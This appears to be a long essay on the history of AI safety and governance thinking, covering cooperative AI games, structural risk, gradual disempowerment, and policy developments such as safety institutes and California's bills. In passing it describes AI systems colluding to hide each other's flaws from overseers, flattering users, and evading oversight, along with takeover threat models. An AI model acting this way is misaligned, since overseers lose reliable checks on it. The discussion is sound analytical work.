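*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a simple case in which slight misalignment is enough for disaster. Two AI agents provide a service together, and each chooses a level of quality from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two levels, and people care only about that. Each agent cares about it too, but also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if they tie.

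If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10 and the other gets 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and they keep undercutting each other until both choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Both choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium.

A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 0 to 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the whole range. An agent that undercuts a tie by one level loses 1 in quality and gains half the bonus, so it benefits whenever the bonus is more than 2. With a smaller bonus, both agents could stay at 7, and better alignment would have solved the problem. But if they could lower quality by a hundredth of a level at a time, any bonus above two hundredths would lead them to start undercutting each other. Whether nearly perfect alignment is good enough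 therefore depends on how small a reduction in quality agents can make.

Conitzer and Oesterheld consider several possible solutions and illustrate them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the first example of two companies deciding whether to test. One solution is to play repeatedly. If each player stops cooperating for good after a single betrayal, cooperation is worthwhile as long as each round counts at least a third as much as the one before. But this doesn't work for events that can't be repeated, such as a nuclear war. Cooperation in repeated games can also be fragile. In a model of players on a social network, small changes in conditions made cooperation collapse suddenly from everyone to no one.

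Unlike companies run by people, programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but rival companies are unlikely to use identical programs. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program that cooperates 1% of the time whatever happens, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. The 1% guarantees that two such programs don't simulate each other for ever. They always cooperate and get 3 each, while a program that always defects against one of them gets 1.03 on average.

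A result like this is hard to classify as either alignment or governance because it is computer science but serves the same purpose as a treaty. Critch complained that the people who thought technically about extinction were almost completely separate from those who thought technically about agent-agnostic processes. One exception he named was *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Allan Dafoe wrote with researchers from DeepMind while running the governance centre at Oxford. Researchers in cooperative AI try to help self-interested people and machines cooperate better without changing their goals.

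### When conflict needs its own research

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, worked out when technical research on such conflict would add anything to ordinary alignment research. They focused on conflicts that none of the systems' owners would endorse after careful reflection, which excludes cases where a ruler orders an unjustified war.

The research matters only if capable systems sometimes fight even though fighting is wasteful. One possible reason is that a system values conflict for its own sake, for example out of spite. Another is that the systems would prefer to settle but can't make credible promises or prove what they know. For instance, a country might want to avoid a war by revealing its strength but be unable to without exposing a weakness.

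Intent alignment must also be either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing the conflict. It is insufficient if a system that tries to do what its overseers want can still draw them into a war. This could happen if developers commit early to a design for systems that can't make credible promises, or if systems unintentionally distort what their overseers want. An earlier catastrophe might also leave people unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

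Developers may be able to make a system less inclined to fight even if they fail to align it. Before it becomes capable enough to hide its aims, they might avoid training it in environments that reward spite. This wouldn't make the system safe, but it could keep a disaster from becoming worse.

The discussion under Critch's post included a test case for the claim that alignment may not be enough. In it, leaders hand military decisions to aligned systems that are bad at bargaining. The systems advise them in good faith to make automatic threats, and something triggers those threats. One participant found it implausible that leaders would delegate so much to such incompetent systems, since AI powerful enough to run a war should be able to forecast one. The reply was that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they were good at this too. This seems a realistic mistake,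 especially for a government that believes its rival has already delegated.

The Center's researchers thought most disagreement was really about how likely such conflicts are and how well particular remedies work. They favoured research on bargaining, to keep aligned systems from locking in disastrous decisions, and on how conflict-seeking preferences arise.

By the mid-2020s, dedicated organisations and government were working on the subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks sorted failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, separates failures in how agents interact from failures in governance practices. In one of its settings, general-purpose agents take part in governance with several centres of authority, which is a multi/multi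 case in Critch and Krueger's terms.

Collusion complicates the case for making AI systems more cooperative. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people want companies to compete on price, and pricing algorithms that learn to cooperate can keep prices high. Some proposals for keeping AI safe also depend on competition between systems, such as one system looking for flaws in another's arguments. If the two could make reliable deals, they might agree not to point out each other's flaws.

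## The argument that the danger lies in social structure

In several of Critch's scenarios, it is hard to name anyone who should have acted differently, since each company only does what its rivals are doing. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts were overlooking harms of this kind. Most people divided the risks from AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives and institutions without malice or a mistake by any one party.

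### Accidents, misuse and structure

In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way its makers didn't intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In misuse, a person uses a working system unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the railways of the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent account, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This helped turn a crisis into a huge war, although many of the decisions were defensive. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

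A more careful engineer could have prevented the car crash, and the fake video needed a forger with bad motives and access to the software. In both cases, somebody could have acted better just before the harm. Such a person is much harder to find in the railway case, because a planner who insisted on a slower timetable would have left his own country exposed and its neighbours just as frightened. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

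Real events don't always fit one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. An engineer could have left the brake on, so this was an accident. But other engineers under the same pressure might well have done the same, and better vision software wouldn't have helped.

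A government can change such pressures at home through regulation and liability, but no authority can do so between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents but thought the United States might build them anyway if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. If he is right, engineers can make each weapon more reliable without ending the race. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers, because many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

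### Three pictures of advanced AI

In September 2020 Dafoe used this idea in an essay on how the field should divide its effort. He described three ways of looking at advanced AI.

Many people in the safety community held what Dafoe called the *superintelligence perspective*, in which one or a few AI agents become vastly more capable than people. It is most useful for thinking about a fast takeoff. Alignment is the obvious priority from this perspective, but Dafoe also saw two governance problems. The first is managing the competition between developers. The second, which he called "constitution design", is settling who controls the finished system and how to share what it produces.

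In the *ecology perspective*, many different AI systems exist side by side, some of them more like services or companies than agents. Drexler's model and Hanson's *Age of Em* are two versions of this view. In Hanson's, machine workers displace people from the economy without any single moment when a superintelligence takes over.

The third perspective is that AI is a *general-purpose technology*, like steam power or electricity. Even fairly mundane AI could make repression easier, markets less competitive and nuclear deterrence less stable. Most economists and policy analysts see AI roughly this way. The three perspectives are compatible, and Dafoe thought even someone mainly afraid of superintelligence should want to understand the politics of the world it would arrive in.

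He then listed ways that AI, seen from the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives, could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One was nuclear instability, which he had already raised with Wiblin and Harris. A country that feared losing its submarines might strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve AI weapons. Another was a shift in power between countries. A rising country can't easily convince a declining rival that it won't exploit its future strength, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Dafoe also worried that AI could bring extreme inequality and lasting totalitarianism, or make democracies worse at deliberating about anything, including AI.

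Dafoe's most general pathway was value erosion. He argued that competitors will give up anything people value, such as privacy or equality, if it hurts their performance, just as racing developers give up safety. Over time, the countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that give up the most could dominate and lock in bad values.

One reader found this confusing, because competition often improves safety, as when car makers advertise it. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took them, so the customers were the ones who didn't want the protection. The reader thought that AI was dangerous because it puts outsiders at risk, and that safety wouldn't be a big problem if AI could kill only its developers and their customers.

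Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help anyone to win, and that competitors can sacrifice too much even if they bear all the risk themselves. He mentioned the "all-pay auction", in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. If two countries compete this way for a prize worth 100, in equilibrium each bids a random amount between 0 and 100, averaging 50, so together they spend the prize's full value on average. If they tossed a coin for it instead, each would have an expected gain of 50 rather than zero.

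This is an extreme case, because the slightest extra effort decides who wins. Dafoe noted that competitors have little reason to sacrifice anything if luck mostly decides the outcome or if one of them is far ahead. So value erosion is mainly a danger when rivals are close and effort affects who wins, much as in the 2013 race model.

### Dafoe's rule and its limits

Dafoe concluded that the more weight people give to a superintelligence gaining a decisive lead through rapid self-improvement, especially if it might happen soon, the more they should concentrate on alignment and on the few groups most likely to build it. Those who give more weight to the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives should spread their effort more widely, because under these perspectives the risk is spread over many more scenarios and existing institutions matter more.

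Even people who expect a fast takeoff would have governance work to do under this rule, since helping a leading developer improve its culture and organisation is not alignment research. Dafoe also pointed out that progress on alignment and on competition can be substitutes, because progress on one reduces how much is needed on the other. But they can also be complements. For example, a technical method for checking what another country's AI systems do could make possible an agreement that nobody would otherwise sign.

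Dafoe concluded that people should work on every promising strand. This follows more easily if technical alignment and governance are complements, because neglecting one then wastes effort spent on the other. If they were perfect substitutes, it would make sense to put everything into whichever needed less effort for the same result, and the case for a mixture would depend on not knowing which that was.

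The rule is also incomplete, because it helps a funder decide how widely to spread money but not whether nuclear stability should come before competition policy. Dafoe admitted that setting priorities had become harder because most subjects could no longer be ignored. He still argued for an "expansive ambitious scope" in his later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

His answer, like Muehlhauser's, was to invest in people who could act later. He guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research came from things other than its findings, such as expertise, credibility and a larger network of researchers. For alignment research, he thought the findings made up a larger share of the value, though still less than half. His example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo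 Szilard see the danger early. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargains over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. Nobody could have written a useful plan for them decades earlier, though well-prepared experts the leaders trusted might have helped.

This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it makes failure hard to notice. If projects keep most of their value even when their findings turn out to be useless, a funder can defend almost any project run by capable people.

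### Gradual disempowerment

Dafoe had mostly described how AI could make wars, bad governments and reckless races more likely. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues made the stronger claim that institutions could slowly stop serving people without a war, a coup or an AI system plotting to take power, and that the result could be permanent.

Proponents of this argument say that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit said that states need their citizens to pay taxes and fight in the army. If machines do the work and the fighting, a government can neglect its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker. He compared this to oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for revenue.

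The same thing could happen in culture, if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. Losses in one area can cause losses in another. People without wages have less leverage over the state, and people who have come to believe that machines should decide will not try hard to get that leverage back. Each step may look sensible at the time, as it does to the companies in Critch's production story. An official who ignores good AI advice, for instance, makes worse decisions.

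The process could start before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people working with AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output fits human values less well, important work will already be drifting away from what people want.

### What the critics say

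Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argued that the convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or leave some people very powerful. People would lose their wages but still own the machines, so the income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Like one participant in the discussion of Critch's stories, he expected the few leaders who mattered to learn of the danger from truthful AI advisers and reach an agreement. Davidson guessed that a future in which researchers solved alignment but everyone still lost power was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

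Kulveit answered that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely more heavily on a state that no longer needed them. Davidson didn't see why they would rely on it more than they do now. Somebody replying on Kulveit's behalf explained that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, and it is a weakness in the idea that people can live off their investments.

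Kulveit also doubted that holding office would guarantee real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in how it raises the money or what happens to it. A reader objected that English kings hadn't lost their power gradually and quietly. Charles I was executed after a rebellion, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. On this view, the history looks more like an ordinary AI takeover, in which the people in charge notice what is happening and fight back.

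Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them. In this scenario, developers gradually stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings, and the few hundred people with real influence persuade themselves that nothing is being lost. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

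In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected on sociological grounds that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. Serious conflict might begin well before the technology arrives, simply because people expect it to.

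Some resistance seems likely. But strikes and refusals to fight work because employers and armies need people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to decline. If they are right, resistance would be most effective early on, when the harm is hardest to see. That counts against Davidson's suggestion that people can leave most of the work until the problem is apparent and more capable AI can help.

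### Are structural risks existential?

Depending on machines is not enough to cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of human influence with no realistic way, then or later, to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that people would lose influence than that the loss would be permanent. Its permanence depends on how hard people resist and what means they still have to do so.

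If Davidson is right and a small elite keeps control, its rule could also be permanent. Lasting tyranny destroys most of humanity's potential, so it counts as existential under Dafoe's definition. Alignment research doesn't prevent it, and machines that reliably obey their owners might even make it easier. Davidson's criticism weakens the case for treating gradual disempowerment as a separate danger, but governance researchers would still have plenty to do.

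Dafoe's other pathways probably matter more as what he called risk factors, which make some other catastrophe more likely. Reducing a risk factor can do more good than tackling the harm directly, just as preventing smoking can save more people from cancer than chemotherapy does. Dafoe cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If AI doubled the nuclear risk, it would add 0.1 percentage points. If calmer competition between developers cut the risk from unaligned AI by a fifth, it would remove 2 percentage points, twenty times as much. Ord's figures are one person's estimates, but anyone who roughly shares them should care about social structure mainly because of its effect on alignment.

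### Could aligned AI repair the structures?

Davidson thought that aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than people, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. He also suggested giving everyone an AI system to represent their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* questions whether this would work, because a corporation's systems can share information and pursue one aim, while systems that serve millions of individuals have millions of aims to reconcile. Corporations could therefore gain influence even if every citizen had an excellent AI representative.

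Good advice may also go unused. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades and have done much less than those reports recommend. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that even people who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Part of the disagreement is again about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said his argument holds if an aligned system is roughly one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He conceded that it fails if an aligned system does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But somebody would have to choose to build such a system and let it overrule its owners, which is a political decision. According to 80,000 Hours, Dafoe has come to think that cooperative AI might be about as important as aligned AI.

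The proposed remedies are still modest. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that companies should keep people involved at set steps so that those people keep their skills and notice problems. A company that does this alone will be slower than its competitors, so the practice would probably require a rule that binds all of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that the danger would remain even if the world survived the more sudden ones, and says he knows of no good solution.

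## How a political opening drew people into policy work from 2023

A rule requiring every AI company to keep people involved needs a government willing to impose it. In 2022, few people in the safety community were asking governments to restrain AI companies, and many thought trying would do more harm than good. By 2024, alignment researchers were testing models for the British and American governments, and a safety organisation had campaigned for a California bill that OpenAI opposed.

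### Reasons to leave the companies alone

Many people building advanced AI were friends of the people who feared it, and some had founded their companies because they shared that fear. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) collects the reasons people gave for not opposing the builders, including several from an earlier post by the blogger Scott Alexander.

One reason against a campaign was that it might slow the wrong companies. Public shaming works best on people who already care, which in 2022 meant the staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, a less careful company or China might take the lead. Defenders of this view asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The answer depends on these made-up dates. Four extra years might not make up for a more reckless developer, but thirty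 might allow so much progress in alignment that even a sceptical company would use the results.

The companies also helped alignment research by paying for safety teams and letting them study the newest models. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected any attempt at regulation to fail, because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies.

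None of this implies that alignment was the bigger problem. Someone could believe racing was the main danger and still refuse to campaign against it. When one sceptic told policy researchers that a deal with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and the sceptic conceded the point.

### Grace's answer

Grace, who worked at the research group AI Impacts, published her essay three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but she had been arguing about the subject for months. Her main complaint was that people put enormous effort into alignment despite its enormous difficulty, yet treated the difficulty of coordination as a reason not to start. She tentatively thought that slowing some AI research would be good, and she wanted people to consider the idea properly before dismissing it.

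She pointed out that societies often hold back from valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with different cultures have mostly avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement. But few of her examples offered governments the military advantage that AI might, and the vaccine ban also shows how much harm caution can do.

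Grace rejected the idea that asking for caution would betray AI researchers, because they don't want to die either. In one survey, the median researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. She also wasn't very worried that regulators would misunderstand the technology, since merely slowing a field down doesn't require understanding it well. That is true of a general slowdown, but a clumsy law that slowed only the careful developers could still make things worse, as opponents of a campaign feared.

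She also questioned whether AI was really an arms race. In one of her simple games, two players each own 10 units and can either build a powerful AI, which costs 1, or hold back. If only one builds, it takes everything the other owns. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. The expected results for one player are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
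| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

A lone builder, for example, has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, for an average of −1. Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. In the 2013 model of racing teams, they can't both hold back, because teams can't choose not to build.

With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. Grace acknowledged that the payoffs were invented and understate how bad extinction would be. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because a player whose rival is already building faces the same risk of extinction either way. Caring more about survival therefore strengthens the case for not starting a race much more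 than the case for dropping out of one alone.

She thought even a short delay would be worthwhile because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and the public might change its mind quickly, as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020.

One reader who had been hesitant about a draft of the essay later thought it had probably been very influential, and that slowing AI had become a much more common goal around that time. The reader was uneasy about how people then argued for slowing AI. Most of the popular arguments, such as those about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, would also justify stopping many technologies that don't threaten anyone's survival.

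### Two public letters

ChatGPT made AI a political subject within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking developers to end all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused. A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) complained that the companies had if anything sped up, and concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". He also listed the regulatory activity that had followed the letter, including the European Union's AI Act. The letter can't have prompted that law, because the European Commission had proposed it in 2021.

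In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that combines technical research with advocacy, released the *Statement on AI Extinction*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories, along with the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of Meta signed. The organisers hoped to bring the subject into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss in politics.

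A pause would have cost the companies money, whereas signing the statement committed them to nothing specific, which is probably why their chief executives could sign it. It also didn't specify whether laws or better engineering should reduce the risk, so people in both alignment and governance could support it. Campaigning had become a job in the safety community, but most of the new posts were inside governments.

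### Governments start hiring

When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived at Britain's technology department in June 2023 to run a new AI taskforce, the department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted a PhD to join. By September, the taskforce had hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three safety organisations, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Their job was to test AI models so that companies would not be left to assess their own.

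Several people from the older arguments about alignment took part. Paul Christiano, who had disputed Critch's production story, joined the advisory board. David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the delegation paper, helped plan the research. ARC Evals, a testing group that came out of Christiano's nonprofit, became a partner.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading companies also agreed to work together on testing. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The following February, Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, had joined the institute as a research director.

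The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) names Jade Leung, who had worked in Oxford's governance programme, as chief technology officer. She helped lead more than 30 technical researchers, who had already tested one advanced model before its release. An alignment researcher and a governance researcher could now hold senior posts in the same small organisation, which funders had once hoped to see at Bostrom's centre.

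There was also policy to draft in the United States. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share their safety test results with the government. According to Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, one of the order's chief architects was Ben Buchanan, who had come to the White House from CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped launch.

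### Inside the American institute

At Bletchley, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would also have an AI safety institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* that Christiano would design and run tests for AI abilities that matter to national security. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, was to work with civil society groups.

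Reich recalls that he and Christiano were hired on the same day and he was roughly the fifth person at the institute. Congress never authorised or funded it, so the department paid for it with what he calls "couch change" from its budget. Stanford lent him to the government, and he thinks one of his main qualifications was that he cost it nothing. Only 20 to 25 people were at a staff retreat that summer.

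The companies had agreed to let the government test new models before release. Reich took no part in those talks but doubts that they were difficult. A company whose model the government had tested could say that an outsider had checked its work, and might protect itself from some liability if something went wrong. Reich often worried that people would mistake the tests for a safety certificate, when they covered only a few specific dangers.

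He also describes how the safety community learned to talk to national security officials. Around 2015 its members spoke of "existential risk" and told stories about a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. Later they spoke of "catastrophic risk" and showed officials how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. He thinks "it worked", though he can't name anyone who planned it. This approach also limited the agenda, because an official worried about bioweapons has little reason to fund research on whether people will slowly lose influence over their institutions.

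### The promises made at Seoul

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), the companies would set thresholds for risks they considered intolerable and, in the most extreme cases, would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* adds that 27 countries and the European Union would work on shared thresholds, including for a model's ability to evade human oversight.

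People had to write these plans and decide what should count as a threshold. Berger and Oehlsen credit the basic design, in which a dangerous ability triggers a specific precaution, to AI companies, the British technology department and nonprofits such as METR (formerly ARC Evals). The work requires technical judgement and an understanding of what a company will accept. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and no authority could punish a company that changed its plan. Less than two years later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

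### Who pays the staff?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary of the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators who were the majority leader's top lieutenants on AI legislation each had such a fellow. A fourth senator, who wanted to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain AI companies now.

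A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had written with Dafoe about structural risk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* includes a comparison of Horizon to a dating app, because Horizon introduces technical people to government offices that wouldn't otherwise find them.

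The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. The newspaper counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their views, but Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put staff in Congress who might write AI law.

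Some of the fellows worked on export controls, which cost American chip makers sales in China, so calling the fellows agents of the AI industry is too simple. But there was still a conflict of interest, even though the money came from a foundation. Open Philanthropy had firm views on which AI risks mattered most, and it was paying people to help officials who were deciding the same question. Lazzaro also notes that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, so legislators without independent technical staff might have relied even more on the companies.

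### California's two bills

The safety community's most open conflict with AI companies was over SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was among the groups that campaigned for the bill.

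The state senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. After advice from industry, Wiener removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a penalty for perjury. The amended bill passed the assembly by 48 to 16 and the senate again by 30 to 9. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents. The company's chief executive had signed the extinction statement sixteen months earlier.

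Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a weakness if small models catch up quickly. But a size threshold also spares start-ups and university laboratories, and a bill that covered them would have had even more opponents.

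Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's liability rule. The companies had already promised at Seoul most of the disclosure that the campaign won, but for the first time the state could fine them for breaking that promise.

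### The reversal in Washington

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. A new order three days later made American leadership in AI the priority. Reich left the institute that month, partly because he didn't know what would happen to it and partly because he had other plans for his sabbatical. In March he said that most of his colleagues were still there, and that no company he knew of had withdrawn from the testing agreements. He thought the focus on national security had helped.

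Both governments then dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the Commerce Secretary re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within NIST. The British institute continued its alignment work under the new name. It now has over 100 technical staff and still lists alignment and control among its subjects.

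Opponents of regulation also began to spend heavily on elections. Berger and Oehlsen write that AI's growing economic importance has created a "well-financed opposition" to many AI safety efforts. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which put laws like SB 53 at risk.

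The European Union has gone further than either American government. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bengio and Rajkumar, who was once the British department's only specialist, were among the outside experts who led the writing of the code that companies can follow to comply with the Act.

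### Demand, supply or changed beliefs

Policy work may have grown because governments suddenly wanted help, because funders trained and paid more people, or because people lost confidence in alignment research. All three probably contributed, but if government demand was the main cause, the growth is weak evidence of which problem people considered most important.

Demand explains the British case best. The government paid for the institute itself and competed with AI companies for recruits. The Frontier AI Taskforce described these recruits as some of the hardest people in the world to hire, which suggests there was no surplus of applicants. The American government also wanted testers, but Congress gave the US institute no money.

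The number of people working on AI policy had started to grow before ChatGPT. CSET and the first fellowships already existed, so officials who wanted advice in 2023 could find someone to give it. The number kept growing after the federal government changed direction, and in 2025 GovAI hosted groups of trainees in both Washington and London for the first time.

When a congressional office offers a fellow a permanent job from its own budget, that is better evidence of demand than when it accepts a fellow for free. The Washington Examiner reports that many fellows receive government job offers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* says that everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Those jobs could include positions at think tanks that depend on the same few funders, so it would help to know how many fellows now work for the government.

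The role of beliefs about alignment is the hardest to assess. Grace's conversations began before the political opening, so some people were already reconsidering their strategy. But she argued that slowing AI might be feasible, not that alignment was hopeless. Someone might have moved into policy just because politics had begun to look easier. Christiano and Irving may not have changed their minds, since testing models for a government was close to their earlier work.

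The best evidence of why people moved into policy would be their own estimates, before and after they changed jobs, of how hard alignment is and how much governments can achieve. Their choice of work is weaker evidence. People who had given up on alignment should mostly want to halt AI development, whereas people responding to demand should do the work governments ask for. Most of the government jobs from 2023 and 2024 involved testing and advice, which suggests that people were responding to demand.

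The political changes since then offer another test of what caused the growth in policy work. If demand was the main cause, policy work for the US federal government should have shrunk after January 2025 while Sacramento, London and Brussels gained people. If funders or changed beliefs were the main cause, growth should have continued in Washington too, with a larger share of the staff in nonprofits rather than government.

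## Why MIRI turned from alignment research to policy, and the opposite route to the same priority

Most people who moved into policy left little record of how they had come to see alignment, but MIRI's staff publicly explained their move. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would prioritize policy and communication over research because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Some others in the safety community also put governance first, but because they think alignment is proving easier than many feared, which leaves misuse, war and concentrated power as the larger dangers.

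### How MIRI lost confidence in its research

MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that smarter machines would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had rejected that assumption, and MIRI turned to making such AI safe.

From 2013, MIRI's researchers concentrated on mathematics. One problem they studied was how a machine that acts only on what it can prove could justify handing control to a successor it had designed. One justification would be a proof that whatever the successor proves is true. But if the successor reasons from the same axioms as the machine, Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules out such a proof, because no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The researchers therefore looked for another basis for trusting the successor.

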